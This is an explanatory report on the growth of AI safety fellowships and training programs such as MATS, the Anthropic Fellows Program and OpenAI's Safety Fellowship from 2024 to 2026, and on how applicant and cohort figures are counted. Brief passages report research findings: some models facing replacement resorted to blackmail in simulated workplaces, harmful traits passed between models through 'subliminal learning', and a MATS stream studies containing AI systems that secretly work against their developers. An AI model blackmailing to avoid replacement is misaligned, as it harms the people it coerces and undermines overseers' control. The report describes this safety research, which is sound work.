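# The growth of AI safety fellowships and research training programs, 2024–2026

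## Kinds of program and what their numbers count

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical work includes interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a trained model), evaluations (testing what a model can and will do) and alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended). Policy work deals with the rules and institutions around AI. Training programs in the field have appeared since the late 2010s, most of them outside universities and free to participants. They last from a few days to several months and aim to turn newcomers into working researchers. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of programs grew, their cohorts got larger and more people applied. How much they grew depends a good deal on the measure, and not all programs use the same one.

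Newcomers can also learn research through a master's degree or a PhD. *AI Safety Research Camp*, a proposal from early 2018 by the founders of an early training program, argued that a short camp would let people who were unsure about research try it without spending years on a degree, though it did not present the camp as a full replacement. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from May 2026, describes two kinds of newcomer. Some have done research in physics, mathematics or cognitive science but have written little code, and others are software engineers who have never designed an experiment. A few months spent on the skills they lack may suit them better than another degree. The guide adds that participants can also finish a paper to show employers and meet people in the field.

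### Five kinds of program

An introductory course explains the field and its main arguments and requires no original research. One example is BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, which lasts about six days. BlueDot also uses the course to find talent, and its staff introduce strong participants to hiring managers and the people who run fellowships.

A bootcamp is a short, intensive course in technical skills, again without original research. ARENA, in London, teaches deep learning, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, and interpretability through programming exercises. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory for people outside the usual academic and company hiring routes, lists ARENA as lasting four to five weeks, with travel, lodging and meals covered. The whole curriculum is also free online, so a count of seats leaves out people who study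 it there. ML4Good runs eight-day bootcamps and adds a governance track, so it fits this technical definition a little loosely.

In a part-time mentored project, a small team works on a research question under an experienced researcher for about three months, usually online and without pay. SPAR is the usual example. Participants can keep a full-time job.

A fellowship in the full sense is a fixed-term, usually paid placement in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. The best known is MATS, a nonprofit program based in Berkeley and London, whose initials formerly stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. For its ten-week round in autumn 2026, MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Large fellowships divide their places into streams, each run by one mentor or team, and much of the selection happens separately within each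 stream.

AI companies run fellowships too. Anthropic has the Anthropic Fellows Program, and OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship in April 2026. These differ from MATS mainly in who selects and pays the fellows, since MATS also draws mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A program's name is a poor guide to its kind. The student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) calls its main introduction to the field a fellowship, but MAIA's *Get Involved* describes an eight-week reading group, which is an introductory course. Anyone who counts "fellowships" by title will include such programs. The kinds also form a rough sequence. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* advises readers to start with a course, move on to a bootcamp, do one or more part-time projects and only then try the full-time fellowships. Someone who follows that advice is counted by each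 program, so the sum of the participant numbers overstates how many people the programs trained.

### The position at the start of 2024

The first AI Safety Camp took place in April 2018 on Gran Canaria. Volunteers had planned a small pilot in a flat for twelve, but 32 people applied, so they booked a hostel instead. They accepted 25, of whom four could not come, and the ten days cost €11,572. Participants formed five teams and largely taught each other, partly because few experts had time to train newcomers. MATS instead built its program around mentors. Its first full-scale round had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*, and the next had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, according to its *Winter 2023*. In summer 2023 MATS had 60 people in its research phase, so growth in places had paused. AI Safety Camp, meanwhile, was worried about money. In January 2024 the EA Forum,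 the effective altruism movement's discussion site, carried an outside assessment of the camp's impact and, a day later, an organiser's post titled "This might be the last AI Safety Camp". Both are listed on the forum's *AI Safety Camp* page. The camp later raised funds for an eleventh edition.

### Places, offers and two kinds of application

A cohort is the group of people a program admits in one round, and its places are the number of people it has room for. The number of places measures supply. It depends on the available money and mentors, and can stay the same even if interest doubles. In the fundraiser for the eleventh AI Safety Camp, for example, the organisers said they would support 10 projects with $15,000, 25 with $40,000 and 35 with $70,000. Places also differ in the amount of training they represent, since eight days at a bootcamp and ten weeks of full-time research each count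 as one place.

Programs usually make slightly more offers than they have places, because some people decline. MATS made 126 offers in summer 2026 for a program of about 120, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, a page from its admissions analysis.

The definitions matter more for applications. A first-stage application is one that someone started and that reached the first step of review, whether or not the applicant finished the later steps. A completed application is one in which the applicant finished every step the program asked for, so an application rejected after the first form still counts as complete. The two counts can differ widely because the later steps take more effort than the first. For the winter of 2024–25, MATS's *Program Overview* describes a short pre-application in October, after which those who got through applied to individual mentors, sometimes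 with interviews. By 2026 the general form took one to two hours, and coding tests, work tests and interviews could follow it.

An acceptance rate is the number of offers or places divided by the number of applications. Suppose a hypothetical program has 100 places, and 2,500 people start an application but only 1,500 complete it. Its acceptance rate can correctly be given as 4%, counting all applications started, or 6.7%, counting only completed ones. If the program has to make 110 offers to fill its places, the rates based on offers are 4.4% and 7.3%. A reader who sees one of these four rates in a headline can't tell which it is.

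This affects comparisons over time most. Suppose the same program shortens its first form the next year, so that 4,000 people start but still only 1,500 finish. The first-stage rate drops from 4% to 2.5%, which looks like a sharp rise in interest, while the completed rate stays at 6.7%. Interest may well have grown somewhat, since 1,500 more people started, but the easier form could account for the whole increase.

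Published acceptance rates also measure different things. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* puts the chance of getting into SPAR in fall 2025 at about 20% for a person who applied to three to five of its projects; someone who applied to only one presumably had a lower chance. For the Anthropic Fellows Program, the same guide divides 32 participants by "2000+" applications to get a rate of at most 1.6%. This rate counts people who took part, who may be fewer than those who received an offer.

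### Applications are not people

One person can account for several applications in a single round. Duplicate entries are rare. MATS (2026), in the overview of its admissions analysis, reports removing between 3 and 24 from each of five cohorts. Choices within a program inflate the numbers far more. Applicants to MATS may pick several research tracks, and the track totals for summer 2026 add up to 3,465, but only 2,203 people applied. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that, later in the process, some applicants apply to one or two streams and others to twenty or more. A program that reported stream applications could therefore claim many times the demand of one that reported applicants, even if the same people applied to both.

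The overlap across rounds is larger. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants said they had applied before. A running total of applications since 2022 therefore counts some people more than once, so it is not the number of people who wanted to enter the field. A total across programs has the same problem, since many people apply to more than one.

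The number of rounds in a year makes this worse, and it can push the figures either way. In 2025 MATS still described itself as twice-yearly, and it first ran a third round in a year in autumn 2026. If a fixed group of 1,000 people applied to a program with 50 places per round, and everyone rejected applied again, two rounds a year would bring 1,000 applications and then 950, or 1,950 in all. Three rounds would bring 2,850, a rise of 46% with no new applicants. The acceptance rate per application in the three-round year would be about 5%, although 150 of the 1,000 people, or 15%, would get in. Real applicant pools turn over much faster, and three-quarters of MATS's summer 2026 applicants were new to it, so the true distortion is smaller but in the same direction.

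Extra rounds can also hide growth. If a program keeps its cohorts at 100 but goes from two rounds a year to three, its yearly places rise from 200 to 300, while a chart of cohort sizes stays flat. Applications per round may even fall if people who would have applied in summer wait for autumn. Applicant numbers also vary by season. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports a smaller pool in each winter round than in the summer round before it. The safest comparison is between summer rounds, using one definition of an application and stating the number of rounds each year.

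### Who publishes the figures

Nearly all of the numbers come from the programs themselves, which publish them mostly when seeking applicants or donations. MATS opened its call for applications to its ninth cohort with how many researchers it had trained and how many now work in the field. The AI Safety Camp fundraiser cites the camp's seven-year record. A long queue of applicants suggests to donors that the program could fill more places with more money, and a low acceptance rate suggests to applicants that a place is worth having. These incentives don't make the figures false, but a program that can honestly calculate its acceptance rate in two ways has a reason to publish the lower one.

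MATS produced its May 2026 admissions analysis to redesign selection for its next round, and the analysis is more candid than a recruiting post. In it, MATS warns that the alumni survey is voluntary and leans toward engaged and successful alumni. The analysis also contains errors, and its tables deserve more trust than the summaries beside them. On the applicant pool page, for example, MATS writes that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but the table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%.

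Outsiders' figures are less independent than they seem. The May 2026 roadmap gives an estimated acceptance rate of 3% to 10% for the full-time fellowships and states that it has no exact rates. Larkin repeats this range and credits the roadmap, so both sources give the same person's guess.

Even an accurate count of applications does not measure how fast the number of working researchers is rising. In *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, Kidd (2025), who helps run MATS, reported that applications to MATS were growing by 70% a year, or multiplying by 1.7, and asked whether this was the growth rate of AI safety. Two days later he added a figure he had heard for BlueDot, whose applications were multiplying by 4.7 each year. The two programs serve people at different stages of training and require very different things of applicants, so there is no reason to expect their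 applications to grow at the same rate.

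## Application and admission records from MATS

MATS has published the longest run of application counts in the field, covering five rounds from summer 2024 (MATS 6.0) to summer 2026 (MATS 10.0). The counts of completed applications come from MATS's May 2026 admissions analysis, and most of the other figures come from its announcements and reports for each round. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Cohort | Season | Application window | Completed applications | Fellows | Mentors |
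|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Winter 2023–24 | — | 429 (may include incomplete ones) | 63 | 20 |
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | Spring 2024 | 1,184 | — | 40 on offer |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024–25 | Sept 11–Oct 6, 2024 | 878 | 77 | 38 |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | Mar 19–Apr 18, 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 57 |
| 9.0 | Winter 2026 | Late Aug–Oct 2, 2025 | 1,296 | 87 | Over 50 |
| 10.0 | Summer 2026 | Closed Jan 18, 2026 | 2,210 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) |
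| 11.0 | Autumn 2026 | May 12–June 7, 2026 | — | — | — |
| — | Winter 2027 | Closed Sept 6, 2026 | — | — | — |

The first row is not from the same series as the others. MATS's retrospective on the fifth round reported 429 applicants without defining who counted as one, so the rise to 1,184 half a year later may partly reflect a different way of counting. The mentor figure is also imprecise, since the retrospective gives 20 mentors in its summary but names 23 further down.

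The size of the summer 2024 cohort is missing from the records, and MATS's running totals only narrow it down. When MATS invited applications for summer 2026, its total was 446 fellows. The other cohorts from summer 2022 to summer 2025 add up to 387, which leaves 59 for summer 2024, probably too few. The total may count people who took part twice only once, because it had risen by just 185, to 631, when MATS advertised the winter 2027 round, although the two cohorts in between should have added 207. Mentors' evaluations also suggest a larger summer 2024 cohort. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists between 76 and 106 evaluations for each cohort from 6.0 to 9.0, so summer 2024 had at least 76 fellows if mentors wrote roughly one evaluation per fellow.

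MATS names each round after the season in which the research takes place, and applications come in well before then. Applications for summer 2025 closed on April 18, two months before the program began, while those for summer 2026 closed on January 18, more than four months ahead. The two summer deadlines were therefore nine months apart rather than a year, which matters when comparing application counts with the release dates of AI models. The winter 2026 deadline, listed as October 2 in MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, was only 108 days before the summer 2026 deadline.

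Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, runs a MATS stream with its own application schedule. Applications for its winter 2026 round were due by August 29, 2025, while MATS expected the other streams to open only in late August, according to its *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, Nanda planned to take about 32 people into a five-week online phase and then about 8 into the twelve-week program. MATS leaves his stream out when it compares streams but includes his applicants in its totals.

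### Where the counts come from

The admissions analysis, dated May 10, 2026, consists of 31 short analyses and has no named author. It is on a website separate from MATS's own, but it draws on applicants' records and mentors' evaluations that an outsider would not have. Notes such as "Saved to project memory" suggest that an AI coding assistant did part of the work. MATS also lists faults that arose during the work, including a software bug that would have emptied the column showing which applicants the streams had ranked. Whoever ran the analysis caught the bug before producing the results.

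Only the summer 2025 count, and not those for 6.0, 7.0 or 9.0, can be checked against an outside figure, though that figure comes from MATS. In the forum discussion *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a commenter who writes of "our mentor acceptance rate" puts that summer's rate for fellows at about 7% of completed applications. With 98 fellows, this implies roughly 1,400 completed applications, close to the 1,454 in the analysis. The comment predates the winter 2026 program, so it can't simply repeat the analysis.

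The counts include a few duplicates, so the analysis gives 2,210 applications for summer 2026 in one place and 2,203 in another. Removing the duplicates would lower each of the five counts by at most 2%.

Besides the mistaken remark about bachelor's degrees, MATS makes two other mistakes in describing its data. It calls the summer 2026 pool (2,210) about twice the size of the winter 2024–25 pool (878), but it is about 2.5 times the size. It also writes that the share of applicants with doctorates has shrunk modestly, but in its table that share rises from 20% to 28% over the first four cohorts and then drops to 8% in summer 2026. The table's summer 2026 column adds up to only 75%, while the other columns add up to between 98% and 101%.

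According to MATS's method note, the figures leave out applicants with no recorded level of education. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants seem to be missing for that reason. The doctoral share would be 33% if all of them had doctorates and 8% if none did. The previous cohort's 28% falls within that range, so the table doesn't show whether the share rose or fell.

### What sets the size of a cohort

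The number of fellows has grown more steadily than the number of applicants, because MATS bases it mostly on factors other than how many people apply. In winter 2023–24, mentors wanted more fellows than MATS could pay for, so it allocated places according to how much one more fellow would be worth to each mentor. It also cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after surveying former participants, many of whom said they would have come for less. MATS estimated that the cut made room for about 18 more people, more than a quarter of the 63 places.

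A year later, MATS was no longer short of funds, according to its announcement for winter 2024–25. It heard from 87 prospective mentors, who together asked for 223 scholars in a round planned for 80. Twelve advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy institutes and funders rated the prospective mentors on a scale from 1 to 10. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted those with an average of 7 or more, and some of those between 5 and 7 to keep a mix of research areas.

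Some of the chosen mentors then accepted fewer scholars than MATS offered them. MATS gave the spare places to other mentors and brought in more mentors from its waiting list, but the cohort still ended at 77 scholars, three below its target. The round had 878 completed applications, and the shortfall came from how many scholars the mentors would take.

For summer 2025, MATS reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors, with the mentors chosen from 115 candidates. MATS (2026) gives 87 fellows and "over 50" mentors for the following winter. The commenter who gave the acceptance rate for summer 2025 also said that 27% of prospective mentors were accepted for the winter round, which would mean that about 185 or more applied. For summer 2026, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest round so far, but these are planned figures and the final numbers may differ slightly.

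On these figures, the number of fellows nearly doubled between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, while the number of mentors grew fivefold. The ratio of fellows to mentors fell from about three to 1.2. Supervision per fellow probably did not increase as much as the ratio fell, because more mentors now share fellows. In summer 2026, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations ran a joint stream in which a project could have a main mentor and several co-mentors. A researcher who helps with one project counts as one mentor, as does someone who supervises four people alone.

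Cohort sizes also don't reflect the extension, six to twelve more months of funded research that fellows can apply for after the main program. MATS reports that 75 of the 98 researchers in the summer 2025 cohort continued into the extension, so for most of them the ten-week main program was the shorter of the two.

### From separate review to central review

For most of the period, applying to MATS meant applying to individual mentors. In the winter 2024–25 and summer 2025 rounds, each mentor set questions and reviewed the answers independently. Applicants saw a mentor's questions only after selecting that mentor, so the application was longer than it first looked. MATS warned that some questions were quite hard and advised that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones.

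This system took a lot of the mentors' time. In winter 2023–24, MATS hired CodeSignal, a testing company, to check applicants' programming skills before mentors chose among them. MATS could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take the test. MATS planned to test more widely in the next round, but each extra application still meant more reading for the mentors, whom MATS already regarded as its scarcest resource.

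MATS describes its winter 2026 application process as partly centralised and summer 2026 as the first round with a central review of all applications. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that, under central review, a language model scored applicants before any stream saw them. Mentors still made the final choice, but from a much smaller pool.

The new process had three stages. In the first, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and picked broad research tracks. A language model then rejected those who clearly fell below a minimum standard and suggested suitable streams for the rest. In the second stage, language models graded the remaining applicants against written criteria. In the third stage, applicants who had passed chose specific streams, and each stream reviewed and ranked its own candidates.

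For the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI systems, MATS combined the grades into one score:

- Total score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Before adding these up, MATS multiplied the research grade by a relevance factor. The factor was 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they had applied to, 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it was distant.

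The relevance factor can outweigh the other scores. A hypothetical physicist might score 8 out of 10 for research, 5 for machine learning engineering, 6 for software engineering, 9 for mathematics and 6 for soft skills. Technical execution comes to 6.1. The total is about 7.0 if MATS treats the research as directly relevant, but 5.4 if it treats the research as distant, and even a perfect 10 for technical execution would not make up the difference. MATS says that it looks for people whom the usual routes overlook, including researchers with no background in machine learning. Under this formula, their totals depend heavily on the model's rating of how relevant their earlier work is.

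### The summer 2026 funnel

After removing the seven duplicates, MATS counted 2,203 applicants. The first screen, which MATS intended to be light, rejected 212 of them and left 1,991. The second stage reduced the pool by another 1,187, to 804.

MATS says the second stage passes about the top 600 applicants by total score, but 804 reached the streams. The 600 most likely refers to the empirical track. Of the 804, 638 had picked that track, and the rest had applied only to other tracks. MATS also mentions some non-standard ways of advancing.

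Of the 804, streams invited 519 to a work test or interview, or went straight to ranking them. They eventually ranked 189, of whom MATS made offers to 126 and put 63 on a waiting list. MATS's table gives the waiting list as 50% of the previous stage, but that is relative to the number of offers; it is a third of the ranked applicants.

The table below follows the tracks that people picked at the start. Someone who picked two tracks appears in both rows.

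| Track picked at the start | Applied | Passed first screen | Reached streams | Ranked | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 1,592 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 600 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 402 | 201 | 30 | 17 |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 341 | 157 | 25 | 20 |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 214 | 69 | 14 | 6 |

The offers in the table add up to 186, though MATS made only 126, because applicants who ticked more than one interest are counted in more than one row. The 36 offers in the Theory row, for example, went to people who had ticked Theory among their interests, and some of those offers may well have been for an empirical stream. The table does show that the round was largely empirical. About three-quarters of all applicants picked the empirical track, as did 107 of the 126 people who got offers.

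After central review, half of the Policy & Strategy applicants who had passed the first screen reached the streams, compared with 40% in the empirical track. Mentors then ranked 15% of the policy group and 23% of the empirical group. The lower share for policy could reflect fewer places in its streams as easily as weaker candidates, and MATS does not break down places by track.

The written remarks don't match the numbers here either. Theory had 242 more applicants than Policy & Strategy, which MATS calls the second-largest track. Compute Infrastructure had lower pass rates than the empirical track at every stage, and Theory had higher ones only when streams ranked their candidates, although MATS says both tracks had better pass rates than the empirical track at most stages.

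The change of process raises a larger doubt about whether the main series counts the same thing in every cohort. All 2,203 people had submitted the first form, but 212 of them failed the first screen and another 1,187 never applied to a stream. Their applications still count as complete, although earlier rounds required applicants to finish more. For example, MATS considered winter 2026 applicants only if they had applied to at least one specific stream. The analysis restricts every cohort to "completed applications" but does not define the term for each one.

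The commenter who gave the 7% figure for summer 2025 also gave an acceptance rate of 4.3% of first-stage applicants. With 98 fellows, that means about 2,280 people entered the first stage, slightly more than the 2,210 applications reported for summer 2026. The applicant pool grew by about half if the 2026 figure is comparable to the 1,454 completed applications in 2025, but hardly changed if it is closer to a count of everyone who started an application. The first form may also have asked for more in 2026 than in 2025, in which case the growth would be somewhere between these two estimates. MATS could resolve this by publishing first-stage and completed counts for both rounds.

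### A third round, new tracks and the Residency

The two rounds of 2025 had a total of 175 fellows, 77 in the first and 98 in the second. The 2026 winter round and planned summer round already came to 207 before the autumn round began. The autumn round runs from September 28 to December 4, and MATS plans to keep to three rounds a year. MATS's page for the autumn round lists the dates, tracks and mentors but not the number of places or applicants. In its admissions analysis, two days before applications opened, MATS predicted that the applicant pool would be at least as large as the summer's.

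The autumn round also added two tracks that opened MATS to people whom earlier rounds had not catered for. The Founding & Field-Building track is for people who want to start organisations or programs. In the Biosecurity track, one stream works on stockpiling protective equipment against engineered diseases, and another uses mathematical models to compare ways of limiting pandemics. MATS also rearranged its other subjects, and the number of tracks rose from five in the summer to seven. If the autumn total is higher than the summer's, part of the increase may come from the new subjects, because some of the people they attract would have had little reason to apply before.

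Winter 2027 will also be hard to compare with earlier rounds. The program lasts twelve weeks instead of ten, and the stipend rises from $5,000 to $6,400 a month, which may draw more applicants. MATS says the first form now takes "a few hours", compared with one or two for the autumn form. It includes two long written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test, but people who applied earlier in 2026 can reuse their details, which makes a second or third attempt easier. Applicants who advance in the empirical track may have to take a three- to five-hour coding assessment before they choose streams. Applications closed on September 6, and MATS plans to send offers in the first half of November. It has not published the number of applicants for this round either.

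MATS has also started the MATS Residency, which it says supports experienced researchers for 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 a year across three intakes. The Bridge track is for people with a research record in another field, such as machine learning professors, who want to move into AI safety. The Anchor track is a two-year staff position, and the Incubation track is for people founding a new research agenda or organisation. The first application window runs from August 25 to October 31, 2026, and the next opens in March 2027. MATS states that the Bridge track is not for people new to research, so residents don't belong in the fellowship series, even if a future MATS total includes them.

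## Fellowships announced by AI companies

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Fellows Program in December 2024, as Rumage reports in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026). *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, the company's announcement, described a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, aimed mainly at mid-career technical workers who wanted to move into AI safety. Applications were due by January 20, 2025, and fellows would choose projects and mentors in March.

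Fellows met Anthropic researchers weekly but were not Anthropic employees. They worked only with open-source models and models available through a public interface. Anthropic hoped that each fellow would be first or joint first author of a paper. The pilot grew out of an informal arrangement of roughly the same size, in which Anthropic researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators the year before.

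The program then grew quickly. In July 2025, Anthropic announced about 32 places for a round starting in October, according to the news aggregator Blockchain.News, which relayed the company's post in *Anthropic Fellows Program 2025* (2025). By January 2026, Anthropic was running several four-month cohorts a year and recruiting for two of them at once.

| Start | Length | Places announced | Weekly stipend (US) | Tracks |
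|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 6 months | 10–15 | $2,100 | Safety |
| October 2025 | — | About 32 | — | Safety |
| May and July 2026 | 4 months | Not stated | $3,850 | Safety, security |
| Late September or October 2026 | 4 months | Not stated | $3,850 | Five tracks |
| January 2027 | 4 months | Not stated | $4,615 (economics and policy) | Five tracks |

Anthropic has not given a size for any cohort since October 2025. Its call for the January 2027 cohort gives only a running total of more than 200 fellows since early 2025. If the first two cohorts filled their planned places, they had 42 to 47 fellows in total, which leaves more than 150 for later cohorts. Anthropic advertised three start dates in 2026 before that call. The later cohorts would average at least 50 fellows per start date if the total includes the autumn cohort, and about 75 if it doesn't. MATS had 382 places over its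 four rounds from winter 2024–25 to summer 2026, so Anthropic's program has grown to about half the size of MATS in under two years.

Anthropic does not give an applicant count in any of these announcements. The only available figure is the roadmap's "2000+", which can't be checked against anything Anthropic has published. A single figure also can't show whether applications to the program rose. Fellows need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Anthropic does not sponsor visas for them, which limits the applicant pool.

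Anthropic's fellowship pay has risen faster than MATS's. Its stipend rose from the equivalent of about $109,000 a year for the first fellows to about $200,000 in 2026. Economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027 are offered $4,615 a week, or about $20,000 a month, roughly three times MATS's cash stipend for that winter. The research budget rose from about $10,000 per fellow a month to about $15,000 a month for computing alone. Some people will apply for the money or the company's name, so a larger applicant pool would not by itself show that more people want to work on safety.

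### What the fellows produce

Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. The topics therefore follow Anthropic's research priorities, but the results are mostly public. In one project, fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the preference. This happened only when both models came from the same base model. Harmful traits could also be passed on this way, and careful filtering of the data did not prevent the transfer. In another project, fellows put 16 models from several companies into simulated workplaces where they could send emails on their own. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, some resorted to blackmail.

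In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers. By mid-2026, it had narrowed the claim to "one of our earlier cohorts", wording that the University of Chicago copied into its listing. Rumage attributes the figure to the first cohort. If that cohort had 10 to 15 people, the figure represents between 9 and 13 fellows.

By the newer figure, over 65% of all fellows, or more than 130 people, have published work from their fellowship. The lower percentage may not reflect a decline, because recent fellows have had less time to publish. "Published work" may also be a broader category than papers. The number of papers must be well below 130, since fellows often write papers together. The subliminal learning paper, for example, had two fellows among its authors.

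### Which tracks count as safety

Anthropic added security first, with a posting for researchers who would help defenders use AI to protect code and infrastructure. The deadline was in January 2026, the same as for the safety program. By May, Anthropic had decided to extend the program "across teams at Anthropic", in the words of a later posting, with five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. A September notice from USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, lists the same five tracks for January 2027, with the last renamed the Anthropic Institute Fellows.

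The program's stated purpose also changed. In January it was "to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", and by the middle of the year it was to "foster AI research and engineering talent".

The safety track fits any reasonable definition of safety training. Most of the security track probably does too, since Business Today reported in May 2026 that it covers risks from AI-assisted hacking. Looking for flaws in ordinary software, though, is closer to conventional cybersecurity. The economics and policy track fits only in part, because its possible subjects include AI governance and early warning signs of future risks, which belong to AI safety, and effects on the labour market, which mostly don't.

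The other two tracks are harder to classify. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers, and companies use it to make models both better behaved and more capable. For these tracks, Anthropic wants people who can train, evaluate and debug large models. Whether a fellow on one of these tracks does safety research depends on the project, and Anthropic has not published a list of fellows by track.

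Anthropic's STEM Fellows program is one of two further fellowships that fall more clearly outside safety training. Anthropic ran it as a three-month pilot in San Francisco in summer 2026 for researchers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and presented it as a step toward "an AI scientist". Fellows tested whether Claude could plan experiments and interpret data, then created data to close the gaps they found. In Anthropic's example, a materials scientist notices that Claude reasons poorly about which form of a material is stable, and builds a system that generates practice problems on the subject.

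In October 2026, Anthropic announced a second round of its STEM fellowship and a fellowship in Conceptual Reasoning for philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, and policy and legal scholars. Both run from January 12 to May 8, 2027. According to Business Today, the pilot had more than 20 fellows, and their tests and datasets are now used in Claude's training. Conceptual Reasoning fellows will write tests for questions without a single checkable answer, such as problems in formal epistemology or the costs and benefits of a regulation. They will also build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train a model by scoring its attempts.

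These fellowships share some vocabulary with safety research, where "evaluations" often means tests for dangerous abilities. Testing whether Claude can plan an experiment could reveal a dangerous ability, and finding where a model is confidently wrong makes it more reliable. But the main aim is to improve the model. STEM applicants need a PhD and several years of experience, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*, and the pay is $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. The STEM pilot gave its fellows Anthropic's internal testing tools, whereas fellows in the main program work mostly with models and software available outside the company.

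The growth figure depends heavily on what is counted. The table below adds Anthropic's fellows to those of MATS. It assumes that Anthropic's 2025 cohorts had 15 and 32 fellows, which means at least 153 of its 200 fellows started in 2026. It leaves out MATS's autumn round, whose size is unknown.

| What is counted | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS only | 175 | 207 | 18% |
| MATS and half of Anthropic's 2026 fellows | 222 | 284 | 28% |
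| MATS and all of Anthropic's fellows | 222 | 360 | 62% |
| The same, with the STEM pilot | 222 | 380 | 71% |

The half in the second row is arbitrary and shows how much would change if many of the 2026 fellows worked on something other than safety. The true share working on safety is probably higher, because most of the new tracks opened late in the period and Anthropic may not include them in its total. Anthropic gives that total in a call for "AI safety research" fellows, which lists security among its research areas but not reinforcement learning or economics. The problem will be larger from 2027. If a cohort of 100 were split equally among the five tracks, only 20 fellows would be in the safety track, fewer than in October 2025.

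### OpenAI and the other companies

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship, a pilot for researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company, on April 6, 2026. The program was scheduled to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, a little under five months, though Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) gives its length as six months. Applications closed on May 3, and OpenAI (2026) promised to notify successful applicants by July 25.

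OpenAI's terms resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI gives each fellow a mentor from the company, a monthly stipend and support for computing costs, and expects them to finish a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows get credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, so they can't inspect unreleased models or see how the company trains them. Its research priorities include oversight of AI agents, methods that protect privacy, and misuse that could do severe harm. It also invites social scientists and human-computer interaction researchers.

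OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many places the fellowship had, and it does not appear to have published the number of applicants or fellows since. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* covers the terms in detail but does not give a cohort size either.

Fellows may work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research and runs its own fellowship. Constellation also handles applications and interviews for Anthropic's main program, and OpenAI gave a Constellation email address for questions about the OpenAI program. The two companies' programs probably attract many of the same applicants.

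OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after The New Yorker published an investigation into the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. The magazine reported that OpenAI had dissolved two internal teams, one working on the alignment of future systems and the other on readiness for highly capable AI. The fellowship had a five-month preparation period, so it was almost certainly not a response to the article. Still, a few months of outside research is a weak substitute for permanent teams with internal access. Campus Technology reported that fellows in such programs typically have no authority over product releases, and that OpenAI did not explain how their findings would affect its products.

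No other large AI company appears to run a comparable fellowship devoted to safety. Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, have student researcher and fellowship programs that place people in research teams for several months, but these cover AI in general, and only some of the work concerns safety. Microsoft and Meta fund outside research through grants, academic partnerships and residencies, often under the name "responsible AI". In June 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of many AI systems acting together (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The money is for research projects rather than a training program, though some of it may support students.

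Google DeepMind staff train newcomers through MATS. Their stream, described in MATS's *Google DeepMind*, covers ways to detect and contain AI systems that secretly work against their developers. OpenAI's safety researchers also mentor a MATS stream, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*. MATS's totals already include the fellows in both streams, so adding them to a total for company programs would count them twice.

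### Training or recruitment

Company fellowships can be seen as extra mentoring for a field short of mentors, or as a way to evaluate potential hires. The evidence for the second view comes largely from Anthropic's postings. In 2024, Anthropic looked for people who wanted to do safety research full-time after the fellowship, without specifying where. By January 2026, it also wanted them to be interested in a full-time job at Anthropic. It promises no one a job, but it tells applicants that a strong performance may show they would be a good fit for the company.

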